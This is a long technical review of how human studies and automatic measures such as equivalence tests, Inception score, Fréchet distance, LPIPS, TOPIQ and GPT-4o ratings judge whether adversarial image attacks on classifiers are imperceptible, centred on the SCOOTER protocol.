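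Participants then read what counts as a modified picture and see six pairs, each containing an untouched photograph and an edited one. To pass, they must pick the edited picture in at least five pairs. Someone who guesses has an 11 percent chance of passing, while someone who is right 90 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance. Fazlija and colleagues made the edits with an ordinary online photo editor rather than an attack, so that participants wouldn't learn the flaws of one method. However, the written instructions list greyscale colouring and unusually sharp edges as signs of modification. SemanticAdv and AdvPP tend to leave such flaws, so participants already knew to look for them.

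Among people who finished the study or failed the comprehension check, 19 to 20 percent failed it in the second and third studies, and 30 to 36 percent in the next three. These rates do not seem consistent, although Fazlija and colleagues describe the pass rates as consistent from the second study onwards. In four of the first six studies, the people who finished, failed or left add up to more than the number invited, so the counts contain errors or overlaps.

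Loose screening of raters can make almost any attack look good. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, asked groups of paid workers to rate how real each picture looked, from 1 to 5. Half the pictures were photographs and half came from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. Workers who only had to be adults with a long, well-approved work record gave the photographs 4.78 and the generated pictures 3.81, a gap of 0.97. Workers with "Masters" status, which Amazon grants for good performance, gave them 4.58 and 2.65, a gap of 1.93, about twice as large. Workers in the first group also worked about twice as fast and agreed with each other much less.

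A small gap is therefore convincing only if the raters have shown that they can detect edits. Fazlija and colleagues also tested how much the strictness of their check mattered. In the cAdv study, they let seven people continue after getting only four of the six pairs right, but left them out of the main results. Including them reduces the gap between genuine and adversarial pictures from 2.59 to 2.54. This implies an average gap of about 2.1 for the seven, so they were worse than the other raters at spotting this attack but still did so easily.

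### Rating 106 pictures

Each participant rates 50 genuine photographs, 50 adversarial pictures from one attack, and six attention checks, one at a time and in random order. The scale has five labelled points:

| Rating | Label |
|---|---|
| −2 | Definitely modified |
| −1 | Probably modified |
| 0 | Unsure |
| +1 | Probably real |
| +2 | Definitely real |

The prototype used a slider from −100 to +100 and described only the ends, which meant certainty. Labelling every point probably helps. When Otani and colleagues replaced general quality labels with specific ones about whether a picture looked real or AI-generated, agreement between raters rose from 0.18 to 0.39 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

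Fazlija and colleagues use six attention checks. Three are badly corrupted pictures, which participants must rate −1 or −2, and three have an instruction written on them to choose a particular answer. They exclude anyone who fails two or more. They also considered filtering out people who answer very quickly or give the same answer many times in a row. In the first three studies, combinations of these filters changed the average rating of adversarial pictures by only about 0.015 and that of genuine ones by about 0.04. Speed is also a poor sign of carelessness here, since faster participants tended to perform slightly better.

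The program draws each person's pictures at random, so participants see different sets and may not see both versions of the same photograph. This works for estimating an average but gives little information about individual pictures. In the AdvPP study, 50 people gave 2,500 ratings to 241 adversarial pictures, about ten per picture. With the same number of ratings, the 2,966 genuine photographs would average less than one each.

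### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Ratings of the same picture tend to resemble each other, and so do ratings by the same person. A suspicious participant may mark everything down, and a photograph with strange lighting may get low ratings from everyone. Treating all the ratings as independent would exaggerate how much evidence there is. Fazlija and colleagues therefore fit a mixed-effects model, which in its simplest form is

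rating = β₀ + β₁g + u + v + e

Here g is 1 for a genuine picture and 0 for an adversarial one, u is how generously this person rates pictures, v is how real this picture looks compared with others of its kind, and e is whatever remains. β₁ is the gap in ratings between genuine and adversarial pictures. The model also gives a standard error, which measures how much the estimated gap would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new people and pictures. The model assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so that moving from "definitely real" to "probably real" counts as much as moving from "unsure" to "probably modified".

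A study can't establish that an attack is imperceptible just by finding that the gap doesn't differ significantly from zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes drawing that conclusion as a common mistake. Suppose a small study finds a gap of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3. The difference isn't significant at the 5 percent level, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the data are consistent with an attack that nobody can see and also with one that people spot easily. If a nonsignificant result counted as proof of imperceptibility, the easiest way to get that proof would be to recruit very few people.

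A very large study, by contrast, can find a statistically significant difference that may be far too small to matter, such as a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is too big. The researcher first chooses a margin, here 0.2, and then tries to reject two claims: that genuine pictures rate at least 0.2 higher than adversarial ones, and that they rate at least 0.2 lower. If D is the estimated gap and SE its standard error, the two test statistics are

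t₁ = (D + 0.2) / SE and t₂ = (D − 0.2) / SE

To reject both claims at the 5 percent level, t₁ must be above about 1.65 and t₂ below about −1.65. Equivalently, the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The large study passes despite the statistically significant difference, because t₁ is 12.5 and t₂ is −7.5. The small study fails because t₂ is 1.0, although t₁ is 2.3.

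In the study of AdvPP, genuine pictures averaged 0.587 and adversarial ones −0.519, a gap of 1.106. The published p-values imply a standard error of no more than about 0.13. At 0.13, t₁ is about 10, which easily rules out the possibility that people found the adversarial pictures much more real than the genuine ones. But AdvPP fails the test because t₂ is about +7 and would have to be below −1.65.

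### Seven attacks and no passes

The first six studies had 346 participants in total. Fazlija and colleagues later ran a seventh, with 50 more people, on GA-DMI-FSA, a variant of an attack that won the 2021 ImageNet contest on unrestricted attacks. GA-DMI-FSA generates its images against a group of substitute classifiers and is designed to stop at the smallest change that works.

| Attack | Participants | Genuine pictures | Adversarial pictures | Gap |
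|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-DMI-FSA | 50 | 0.487 | −0.518 | 1.006 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 0.587 | −0.519 | 1.106 |
| ACA | 50 | 0.715 | −1.155 | 1.870 |
| SemanticAdv | 74 | 0.921 | −1.063 | 1.984 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 1.000 | −1.386 | 2.386 |
| cAdv | 61 | 0.919 | −1.674 | 2.593 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 1.029 | −1.687 | 2.716 |

(Gaps come from the unrounded averages.)

Even the smallest gap is five times the margin. But failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that people saw a difference, because a study with too few people can fail even when the true gap is zero. The usual next step is an ordinary test for a difference. For example, *Assessment of Diagnostic Competences With Standardized Patients Versus Virtual Patients*, which compared two ways of testing diagnostic skill, used a difference test wherever the results didn't support equivalence.

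SCOOTER's published results already show that participants rated all seven attacks as more modified than genuine pictures, by more than the 0.2 margin. In the GA-DMI-FSA study, the p-value for the claim that the gap is at least 0.2 was 0.99985. Subtracting this from 1 gives the p-value for the opposite test, 0.00015. If the true gap were exactly 0.2, a study like this would find one as large as 1.006 only about once in 6,600 tries. In the other six studies, the p-value rounds to 1.000, so the evidence is at least as strong as about one in 2,000. For AdvPP, the figures give a range of roughly 0.85 to 1.36 for the true gap.

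### Where the margin came from

A margin should be the smallest difference that matters. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients often rate by marking a line 100 millimetres long. Researchers treat 9 millimetres as the smallest important change because that is when patients report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal".

Fazlija and colleagues had no comparable evidence about attackers or viewers. Instead, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three studies and looked at how much the average rating of genuine pictures varied between groups. The SemanticAdv study had the widest range, with group averages from 0.748 to 1.114 around a full average of 0.921. A margin of 0.2 covers those fluctuations.

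This shows that 0.2 is about the smallest difference that can be distinguished from noise, but not whether it would matter to an attacker. If one viewer in 20 is sure that a picture is fake and nobody else suspects anything, the average may differ by only 0.2, but at a checkpoint with a single guard, about one attempt in 20 would be discovered.

Basing the margin on noise also creates a bad incentive. Careless raters give more erratic answers, which widen the margin and make the test more lenient, so a research team that wanted its attack to pass could benefit from poor data. Anyone reusing SCOOTER should therefore keep the published margin or justify a new one based on the consequences of being noticed.

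Other fields have the same difficulty. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* found no earlier results that showed what size of change was meaningful, so it used 0.10 standard deviations, a conventional small effect. SCOOTER's margin is slightly looser, at about 0.15 standard deviations of the ratings of genuine pictures.

Fazlija and colleagues also applied the margin to the three studies from which they derived it, so for those studies it wasn't truly set in advance. Even so, the attacks still fail the test. AdvPP would have needed a margin of more than 1.1 to pass, which is larger than the full step on the scale from "unsure" to "probably real".

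### What the gaps may exaggerate

The participants were unusually alert because they had reasons to suspect edits that a person scrolling through photos on a phone does not have. The advertisement read, "How good are you at detecting modified images?" The instructions explained what edits look like, half of the pictures were edited, and a leaderboard rewarded accuracy.

The protocol is much better at showing that casual viewers won't notice an edit than at showing that they will. If trained people who are looking for edits can't see any, casual viewers almost certainly won't either, but casual viewers may still miss edits that trained people notice.

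The genuine and adversarial pictures may also have differed in size. Fazlija and colleagues kept the genuine photographs at their original dimensions, apart from some cropping, but ran DiffAttack at 224 by 224 pixels and AdvPP at 256 by 256. Unless the website corrected for this difference, participants could have identified the fakes by size or sharpness alone. Researchers could measure this effect by shrinking some untouched photographs in the same way and mixing them in as a third group.

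The comparison isn't fully matched either. The genuine pictures come from the whole collection of 2,966, but the adversarial ones come only from photographs on which the attack succeeded. If those photographs already looked odd, some of the gap existed before the attack. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap, however. AdvPP's gap would shrink to 0.2 only if the originals of its pictures averaged about −0.3, and Fazlija and colleagues had checked the collection by hand and removed anything that looked edited.

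The participants weren't representative of the public. Their median age was 29, South Africans were overrepresented, and people from Asia and the Americas were underrepresented. They also used different screens because they took part at home. Fazlija and colleagues compared average ratings by age, sex and the time of day people took part, and found no group whose gap fell within the margin. It's therefore unlikely that one unusual group produced the overall result, but these comparisons can't show how people outside these groups would respond.

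### Why the attacks are hard to rank

Whether SemanticAdv or ACA seems harder to notice depends on whether one compares the average ratings of their pictures directly or compares how far those ratings fall below the ratings of genuine photographs. SemanticAdv's pictures had the higher average rating, −1.063 compared with −1.155 for ACA's. But genuine photographs averaged 0.921 in the SemanticAdv study and 0.715 in the ACA study, so ACA had the smaller gap.

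The genuine photographs came from the same collection every time, but their average rating ranged from 0.487 when shown with GA-DMI-FSA images to 1.029 when shown with Natural Color Fool images. This is probably because obvious fakes, such as lizards turned bright red, show people what to look for, while subtle fakes make them suspicious of genuine photographs with features such as odd lighting. Participants also spent longer on each picture with AdvPP and ACA, about 8 seconds compared with 6 to 7 for the other four attacks in the main series. The AdvPP study took 23 minutes and 36 seconds on average, which reduced its pay to about £6.90 an hour. Fazlija and colleagues suggest paying each participant up to £3.30 in studies of such attacks.

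*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern with generated faces. When a weak generator made the fakes, people mistook 1.7 percent of them for real and 5.9 percent of the real faces for fake. With StyleGAN, a much better generator, the figures were 62.2 and 39.3 percent.

Because the context affects ratings of genuine pictures, the gap is a fairer measure than the adversarial average alone. Comparisons between studies are still imprecise, since each study used different people and the context may affect the two kinds of picture differently. The seven studies support a broad ranking, with GA-DMI-FSA and AdvPP clearly ahead of Natural Color Fool and cAdv. They don't establish that GA-DMI-FSA is harder to notice than AdvPP, whose gap is only 0.1 larger. To settle that, researchers would need to randomly assign people to the two attacks and run both studies at the same time.

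### How HYPE and the text-to-image protocol differ

SCOOTER borrows from two protocols for judging image generators. In the cheaper version of HYPE, each person labels 50 real and 50 fake pictures as real or fake, with no time limit. Zhou and colleagues tell participants that half are fake, because otherwise workers might learn the proportion from each other on forums and approach the task differently. The score is the percentage of wrong answers, so 50 percent means guessing. A test takes 30 people and costs about $60. In the other version, each picture appears for between a tenth of a second and one second, and the score is the shortest time in which a person can reliably tell real from fake. This version could suit an attack that people see only briefly.

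Fazlija and colleagues criticise HYPE for lacking appropriate participant filters. That seems harsh, because in HYPE, Zhou and colleagues admit only people who have correctly labelled at least 65 percent of both the real and the fake pictures in a 100-picture trial. They also pay two cents for each correct answer in the main test, which gives people a reason to stay attentive. HYPE does lack a colour-vision test and a stated margin. Its confidence intervals come from repeatedly resampling the raters, so unlike intervals from a model with separate picture effects, they may not fully reflect chance differences in which pictures were shown.

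One HYPE result shows what a pass might look like. On pictures of celebrities' faces only 64 pixels across, people got 50.7 percent wrong when StyleGAN made the fakes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.2 to 53.1. This would have met a margin of 5 percentage points around guessing if Zhou and colleagues had set one beforehand. But on faces 1,024 pixels across, people got 27.6 percent wrong with the best StyleGAN version tested, so they could usually tell real faces from fakes.

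Otani and colleagues ask people how real a generated picture looks and how well it matches its text prompt. Three people rate every picture, which gives more information about individual pictures than SCOOTER usually does. Otani and colleagues designed the protocol partly because published evaluations were hard to check. Of 37 papers on text-to-image generation, 20 included human judgements, but only four stated how many people rated each picture and none reported how well the raters agreed. The protocol has no attention checks like SCOOTER's, and relies mainly on admitting workers with Amazon's "Master" status. Amazon doesn't explain how it awards that status, and other platforms don't offer it.

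### Could an imperceptible attack pass?

Fazlija and colleagues chose 50 participants because the average ratings barely changed between simulated groups of that size. But they drew those groups from only 61 to 74 people, so any two groups shared most of their members and were bound to give similar averages. If nobody appeared twice in a group, the standard correction for this overlap roughly doubles the standard error. For the average rating of genuine pictures, it rises from 0.03 to 0.04 in the simulations to between 0.06 and 0.07 for 50 new people.

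The gap depends on two averages, so its standard error is larger than either average's, at about 0.08 to 0.09 if their errors are unrelated. With a standard error that large, an attack with a true gap of zero would pass the equivalence test only about 40 to 60 percent of the time. Raising the chance to 95 percent would take roughly 100 to 130 people, or two to three times as many as SCOOTER recommends. These estimates are rough because they account only for differences between people and come from attacks that were easy to notice.

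Too few pictures can cause the same problem. GA-DMI-FSA produced only 108 adversarial pictures that fooled the victim model, and the two published p-values for that study imply a standard error of about 0.21 for the gap. If the measured gap had been zero with the same standard error, the 90 percent confidence interval would have run from about −0.35 to 0.35, and the attack would have failed. More participants alone might not fix this, because they would not remove the uncertainty about how typical those 108 pictures are.

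The seven failures still hold, since their gaps are much too large to blame on small samples. But a future attack with a gap near zero could fail simply because the study was too small, and its creators might wrongly conclude that people can see the changes. They should estimate the chance of passing beforehand and recruit accordingly. All seven studies come from the team that designed the protocol, and other groups appear to have used it rarely or not at all. An independent repeat of the AdvPP study, with more people and with pictures matched for size, would be a useful check on both the attack and the method.

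## Using automatic quality measures

Studies with human raters are expensive, while a program can score thousands of pictures for a few dollars or less, so many researchers report automatic measures instead. Some measures score a whole set of pictures, and others compare each picture with its original. Researchers have also asked a large AI model to rate pictures as a person would. Adversarial pictures are an especially hard test for these methods because most of the methods rely on a neural network similar to the ones attackers try to fool.

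### The Inception score

The Inception score needs only the generated pictures and Inception, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, give the formula as

IS = exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))])

Here p(y|x) is the list of probabilities that Inception gives the classes for one picture, x, and p(y) is the average of these lists over the whole set. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities departs from another. For each class, it multiplies the first probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, then adds up the results. E is the average over all the pictures. The exponential (exp) only makes the scores easier to compare.

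The score is high if Inception assigns each picture to one class with high probability and the pictures fall into many different classes. It is 1 if every picture gets the same list of probabilities, and 1,000 if Inception assigns each picture to one class with probability 1 and the pictures cover all the classes equally.

Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and half of the pictures get each label. If the network is 90 percent confident in every label, each picture's divergence is

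0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368

and the score is exp(0.368), or about 1.44. Now suppose an attack makes the network label every cat "dog" and every dog "cat", with 99 percent confidence. The two labels are still equally common, so the divergence rises to about 0.637 and the score to about 1.89 out of a possible 2. The score has improved although every label is now wrong, because the correct label doesn't appear in the formula.

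Other attacks would lower the score without making the pictures look worse. If an attack makes the network label every picture "dog" with the same confidence, the score falls to 1, because each picture's probabilities match the average. The score also falls almost to 1 if the attack stops as soon as each label changes, when the network is perhaps only 51 percent confident. Both examples assume the attack fools the network that computes the score. If it fools only a different network, the score may hardly change.

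Barratt and Sharma raised the score by attacking Inception itself. They took pictures from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and altered each one in small steps to make Inception more confident in a chosen class. They went through all 1,000 classes in turn. The altered pictures scored about 900 but looked no more natural than before. When they started from random pixels instead, the score reached 986. Real ImageNet photographs scored about 64, and real CIFAR-10 photographs about 10.

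The score's inventors found that it agreed well with people's judgements of generated pictures, and warned that optimising it directly would produce adversarial examples. Barratt and Sharma accept this agreement for ordinary use. But an attacker who raises a classifier's confidence in a wrong label is optimising something very close to the score, so we can't expect the score to agree with people's judgements of adversarial pictures.

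The score also varies for reasons unrelated to the pictures. The same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs scored 9.7, 10.9 and 11.2 with three versions of the network that were about equally accurate on ImageNet. Inception's ten most common labels for those photographs included "milk can" and "fox squirrel", neither of which is a CIFAR-10 class. Barratt and Sharma therefore recommend the original score only for generators trained on ImageNet. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) argues that in practice the score mainly measures variety, which doesn't help an attacker who needs one convincing picture.

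Fazlija and colleagues left the Inception score out of their comparison of attacks because it depends on the labels of a particular model.

### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance compares a set of generated or altered pictures with a set of genuine ones. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. A program then calculates the average features of each set, M, and their covariance, C, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, give the distance as

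‖M₁ − M₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The first part is the squared distance between the two averages. The second part compares the covariances, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature averages 10 for genuine pictures and 11 for adversarial ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 3, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower distance is better.

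The distance depends on the network that supplies the features, so it may not reflect how noticeable a change is to people. When that network is Inception, the measure is called FID. Inception learned features that help it tell classes apart, and colour may matter little for that, so recolouring a lizard bright red might add little to the distance. A faint pattern that nobody notices can greatly change a network's features, as the original norm-bounded attacks showed, and so make the distance too high.

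In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared 17 measures with people's judgements of pictures from many generators. People found pictures from diffusion models the most realistic, but common measures such as FID didn't reflect this. The researchers then tested other feature networks and found that the information in a network's features depends strongly on how it was trained. They recommended a version of DINOv2, a network that learns from pictures without labels. Fazlija and colleagues followed this advice and used DINOv2 features to compare the SCOOTER attacks, so their distances can't be compared with FID values from other papers.

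The way a program resizes pictures can also affect the FID. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work by Parmar and colleagues, who found that common software introduces jagged artefacts when resizing and that inconsistent resizing choices can lead to very different FIDs. If an attack resizes its pictures, part of the measured distance could therefore come from the resizing.

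### Why small sets get worse distances

The Fréchet distance is biased upwards when a set contains few pictures. Two random samples from the same collection never have exactly the same averages and covariances, so the measured distance between them is above zero even though the true distance is zero. Chong and Forsyth showed that the average distance measured with N pictures is approximately

true distance + K/N

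where K is a constant for a given generator. If K is 50,000, the bias adds 1 to the distance with 50,000 pictures, 50 with 1,000 pictures and 200 with 250 pictures.

Using the same number of pictures for every generator doesn't fully solve the problem, because the size of the bias also differs between generators. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs with identical designs and found that the first had the better FID at one sample size and the second at another. So when two generators are close, the bias can determine which one scores better, even if the sets are the same size.

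Their remedy is to measure the distance for several values of N, plot the results against 1/N, and extend the line to where 1/N is zero. For example, if the distance is 20 with 5,000 pictures and 15 with 10,000, halving 1/N lowers the distance by 5. Reducing 1/N to zero would lower it by another 5, so the estimate for an unlimited number of pictures is 10. In practice, researchers fit the line to more than two points. *ArtFID* (2022), which applies the method to pictures redrawn in an artist's style, describes subsets of at least 5,000 pictures, which is more than any SCOOTER attack produced.

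The Inception score has the opposite bias. A small set seems less varied than its source, which lowers the score.

### Six attacks in reverse order

Fazlija and colleagues found that ranking their six main attacks by Fréchet distance gave the exact reverse of the ranking by human ratings. Natural Color Fool had the best distance and the worst rating, while AdvPP had the worst distance and the best rating.

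| Attack | Average human rating | Fréchet distance | Adversarial pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.519 | 1,865 | 241 |
| SemanticAdv | −1.063 | 1,329 | 422 |
| ACA | −1.155 | 793 | 1,270 |
| DiffAttack | −1.386 | 696 | 1,341 |
| cAdv | −1.674 | 548 | 914 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.687 | 147 | 2,735 |

(Each count is the attack's success rate multiplied by the 2,966 photographs it tried to alter, so it is approximate.)

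Fazlija and colleagues call Natural Color Fool's low FID "especially alarming", because researchers commonly use FID as their main measure of realism. But the number of pictures could explain much of the reversal. The attacks that people noticed least also tended to succeed least often, which left fewer pictures to measure. Except for cAdv, the attacks with fewer pictures always had higher FIDs.

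A rough calculation, which is not part of their analysis, can show how large this effect could be. Suppose K is the same for all six attacks. Natural Color Fool's bias can't exceed its whole distance of 147, so K can be at most 147 × 2,735, or about 402,000. At that maximum, AdvPP's bias would be 402,000 / 241, or about 1,668, and its corrected distance would be 197. The other corrected distances would be 0 for Natural Color Fool, 108 for cAdv, 376 for SemanticAdv, 396 for DiffAttack and 476 for ACA. AdvPP would move from last place to third. The difference between AdvPP and Natural Color Fool would shrink from 1,718 to 197, so set size could account for up to 89 percent of the original difference.

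This is the most that set size could explain under these assumptions. If K were half as large, the corrected ranking would still be the exact reverse of the human one. K probably differs between attacks, and Chong and Forsyth tested their formula on much larger sets. The calculation therefore shows only that set size could have caused most of the reversal.

The number of features is another reason to suspect a large bias. The version of DINOv2 that Stein and colleagues recommend describes each picture with 1,024 numbers. A set of 241 pictures can vary in at most 240 independent directions, so if Fazlija and colleagues used that version, AdvPP's pictures would appear to have no variation in the other 784. This missing variation adds to the measured difference from the genuine photographs, however good the pictures are.

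The sets also differ in subject matter. AdvPP's 241 pictures can cover at most 241 of the roughly 1,000 classes in the collection, while Natural Color Fool succeeded on almost every photograph. Even the unaltered originals of AdvPP's pictures would differ, as a set, from the full collection.

Researchers could measure both effects with the published pictures. They could draw 241 genuine photographs at random and calculate their distance from the rest. If that distance came to about 1,600, most of AdvPP's distance would be due to the size of its set. Repeating the calculation with the 241 originals that AdvPP altered would add the effect of the particular subjects.

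The kernel distance, reported in the same comparison, supports the suspicion about set size. It also compares the features of two sets, but its usual estimate isn't systematically higher for small sets, although it varies more from sample to sample. AdvPP came second on this measure at 0.049, behind SemanticAdv at 0.041 and ahead of Natural Color Fool at 0.067. However, DiffAttack and ACA had by far the worst kernel distances, at 0.408 and 0.235, even though people rated both more favourably than Natural Color Fool and cAdv. Removing the set-size bias from the Fréchet distance therefore probably wouldn't make it agree with people's ratings either.

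Fazlija and colleagues also combined eight automatic measures into one score. For each measure, the best attack received five points and the worst none. Natural Color Fool came first with 31 points out of 40, AdvPP had 17, and ACA came last with 11. This total is weak evidence about any attack, because ranking turns tiny differences into whole points. Precision, for example, is the share of adversarial pictures whose features lie close to those of genuine pictures. It ranged only from 0.958 to 0.999, but the best attack still received five more points than the worst.

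Density, another of the eight measures, counts how many genuine pictures have a given adversarial picture in their neighbourhood. It is scaled so that two samples from the same source should score about 1. DiffAttack scored 6.3 and received full points. But a score so far above 1 more likely means that its pictures are clustered around the most typical photographs, which would fit the overly smooth textures the researchers noticed.

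### Comparing a picture with its original

Full-reference measures compare each altered picture with its original, so the number of pictures in the set doesn't bias them. They can't score a picture generated from scratch, because it has no original.

The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. A program squares the change in each stored value, averages the squares to get the mean squared error, MSE, and calculates

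PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every value changes by 10 brightness steps, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is about 28. If 1 percent of the values change by 100 steps and the rest stay the same, the MSE is also 100, so a slight overall brightening and an ugly blotch can get the same PSNR.

Other measures are designed to be closer to human vision. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures in small patches. LPIPS compares the pictures' features at several layers of a neural network, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. TOPIQ, from 2024, uses features that represent the picture's content to give more weight to damage in the important parts.

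Shaar and colleagues reported several of these measures for the four attacks in their study with eight participants. The automatic results below are for attacks made using a ResNet-50 network, but the researchers don't state which network they used for the pictures participants saw.

| Attack | People called original | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
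| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 23.3 | 0.124 | 49.0 |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 25.9 | 0.323 | 95.8 |
| Latent transfer attack | 19.0% | 22.3 | 0.235 | 96.9 |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 26.9 | 0.232 | 121.1 |

P2FA had the best PSNR of the attacks, although people noticed it most often. Its PSNR was higher than the 26.0 for photographs that the researchers compressed and rebuilt without any attack. LPIPS correctly put DiffAttack well ahead, but it ranked P2FA second and GI-FGSM last.

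FID put the four attacks in the same order as people did. The order stayed the same when the researchers made the attacks with a ResNet-152 network. With a third network, VGG-16, only the latent transfer attack and GI-FGSM changed places, and people had rated those two almost equally. Each attack altered the same 1,000 photographs, whereas the SCOOTER sets differed greatly in size and subject. The agreement between FID and people here therefore fits the view that unequal sets caused much of the reversal in SCOOTER. However, a random ordering of four attacks would match people's order one time in 24, so the agreement is only suggestive.

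An attacker can also get a good score by optimising the measure as part of the attack. If the search for an adversarial picture penalises a high LPIPS distance, the resulting picture will tend to have a low distance but may have flaws that LPIPS misses. A fair evaluation therefore needs a measure that the attack didn't optimise.

### Fifteen measures and 5,600 pictures

A measure can rank attacks well without identifying which individual pictures look fake. Fazlija and colleagues tested this by comparing 15 full-reference measures with people's average rating of each adversarial picture. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

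| Attack | Best of the 15 measures | Its correlation | TOPIQ's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | TOPIQ | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| DiffAttack | TOPIQ | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| cAdv | PieAPP | 0.169 | −0.057 |
| Natural Color Fool | PSNR | 0.149 | 0.127 |
| ACA | TOPIQ | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| AdvPP | TOPIQ | 0.097 | 0.097 |

TOPIQ agreed best with people for four attacks, but the agreement was even moderate only for SemanticAdv. SemanticAdv shifts the colours of a whole picture, so the size of the shift may be a reasonable guide to how odd the picture looks. For AdvPP, the best correlation was 0.097, which could easily be chance with 241 pictures, especially since it is the highest of 15.

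These figures may understate how well the measures work, because some of the average human ratings are unreliable. In the Natural Color Fool study, 61 people gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 pictures, which is fewer than two per picture. Suppose real differences between pictures account for a fifth of the variation in single ratings. A measure whose true correlation with people's judgement is 0.5 would then show a correlation of only about 0.27 in that study, and about 0.42 in the AdvPP study, which had about ten ratings per picture. Noise could therefore make a fairly useful measure look weak in the Natural Color Fool study, but it is unlikely to explain the AdvPP result.

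A more basic problem is that full-reference scores fall with any departure from the original, and SCOOTER participants didn't have the original to compare against. ACA changes pictures the most and had the worst average TOPIQ score of the six attacks, at 0.278, but its human rating was among the best three. Full-reference measures are better suited to attacks whose viewers will have the original.

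Fazlija and colleagues conclude that per-image measures seem more suitable than distances between sets of images, but their averages give little support for this. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation with average human ratings is about 0.37 for TOPIQ, a per-image measure, and 0.43 for the kernel distance, which compares sets. With only six attacks, neither correlation differs clearly from chance. TOPIQ does much better than the Fréchet distance, whose correlation is −1, but the unequal sets make that comparison unfair.

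They also tested whether pictures that fool more classifiers look more or less modified. They ran each adversarial picture through four more classifiers and counted how many it fooled. The correlation between this count and human ratings ranged from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv, so the count can't replace asking people.

### Asking GPT-4o instead of people

Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts both text and images, to rate all 2,966 genuine photographs and 6,924 adversarial pictures. GPT-4o rated one picture at a time on the same five-point scale, using written guidance based on the participants' instructions but no example pictures. Rating 2,966 pictures would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a human study.

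GPT-4o rated 95.8 percent of the genuine photographs positively. The table shows how often it rated adversarial pictures negatively. It also shows the difference between the average ratings of genuine and adversarial pictures, both for GPT-4o and for people.

| Attack | Rated as modified by GPT-4o | Gap in GPT-4o's ratings | Gap in people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 1.31 | 1.11 |
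| ACA | 61.4% | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 89.1% | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 94.7% | 3.31 | 2.72 |

GPT-4o did well at catching pictures from four of the six attacks, much less well on ACA, and badly on AdvPP, where it missed about seven in ten. A screen is most needed for attacks like AdvPP, because people find AdvPP pictures the hardest to notice.

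GPT-4o's gaps are more useful, since their rank correlation with people's gaps across the six attacks is about 0.83, far higher than for TOPIQ or the kernel distance. They put AdvPP, ACA and SemanticAdv in the same order as people's gaps, and the other three are nearly tied. Even AdvPP's gap of 1.31 is well above SCOOTER's margin of 0.2, so GPT-4o's ratings would have correctly suggested that the attack wasn't imperceptible.

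GPT-4o missed most AdvPP pictures partly because it rarely called anything modified. It gave a positive rating to all but 4.2 percent of the genuine photographs. With a hit rate of 29.5 percent and a false-alarm rate of at most 4.2 percent, its sensitivity, d′, was at least 1.2. A d′ of 1.2 corresponds to about 80 percent correct in a pair test. A stricter rule, such as treating any picture not rated "definitely real" as suspicious, would catch more AdvPP pictures but also reject more genuine ones. Readers can calculate this trade-off from GPT-4o's individual ratings, which Fazlija and colleagues published.

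GPT-4o may have had an advantage with the genuine photographs because they come from ImageNet, which has been public for years, and its training data may have included some of them. A test with new photographs would show whether its false-alarm rate stays as low. An attacker could also design pictures to fool the screening model, but none of the six attacks was designed to do this.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and companies have since released far more capable models. A newer model might catch more AdvPP pictures, but it might also use the scale differently, so researchers would need to compare its ratings with people's again. The published SCOOTER pictures and human ratings make this comparison easy, although a newer model may have seen those pictures in training too.

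### Choosing a measure for the job

Full-reference measures are most useful for adjusting a single attack. Shaar and colleagues periodically smoothed their attack's changes at varying strengths. LPIPS and FID improved as the smoothing got stronger, while the average success rate fell from 97.8 to 82.3 percent. The attack and the photographs stayed the same, so the measures give a reasonable indication of which settings damaged the pictures more, but not of whether people would notice the difference.

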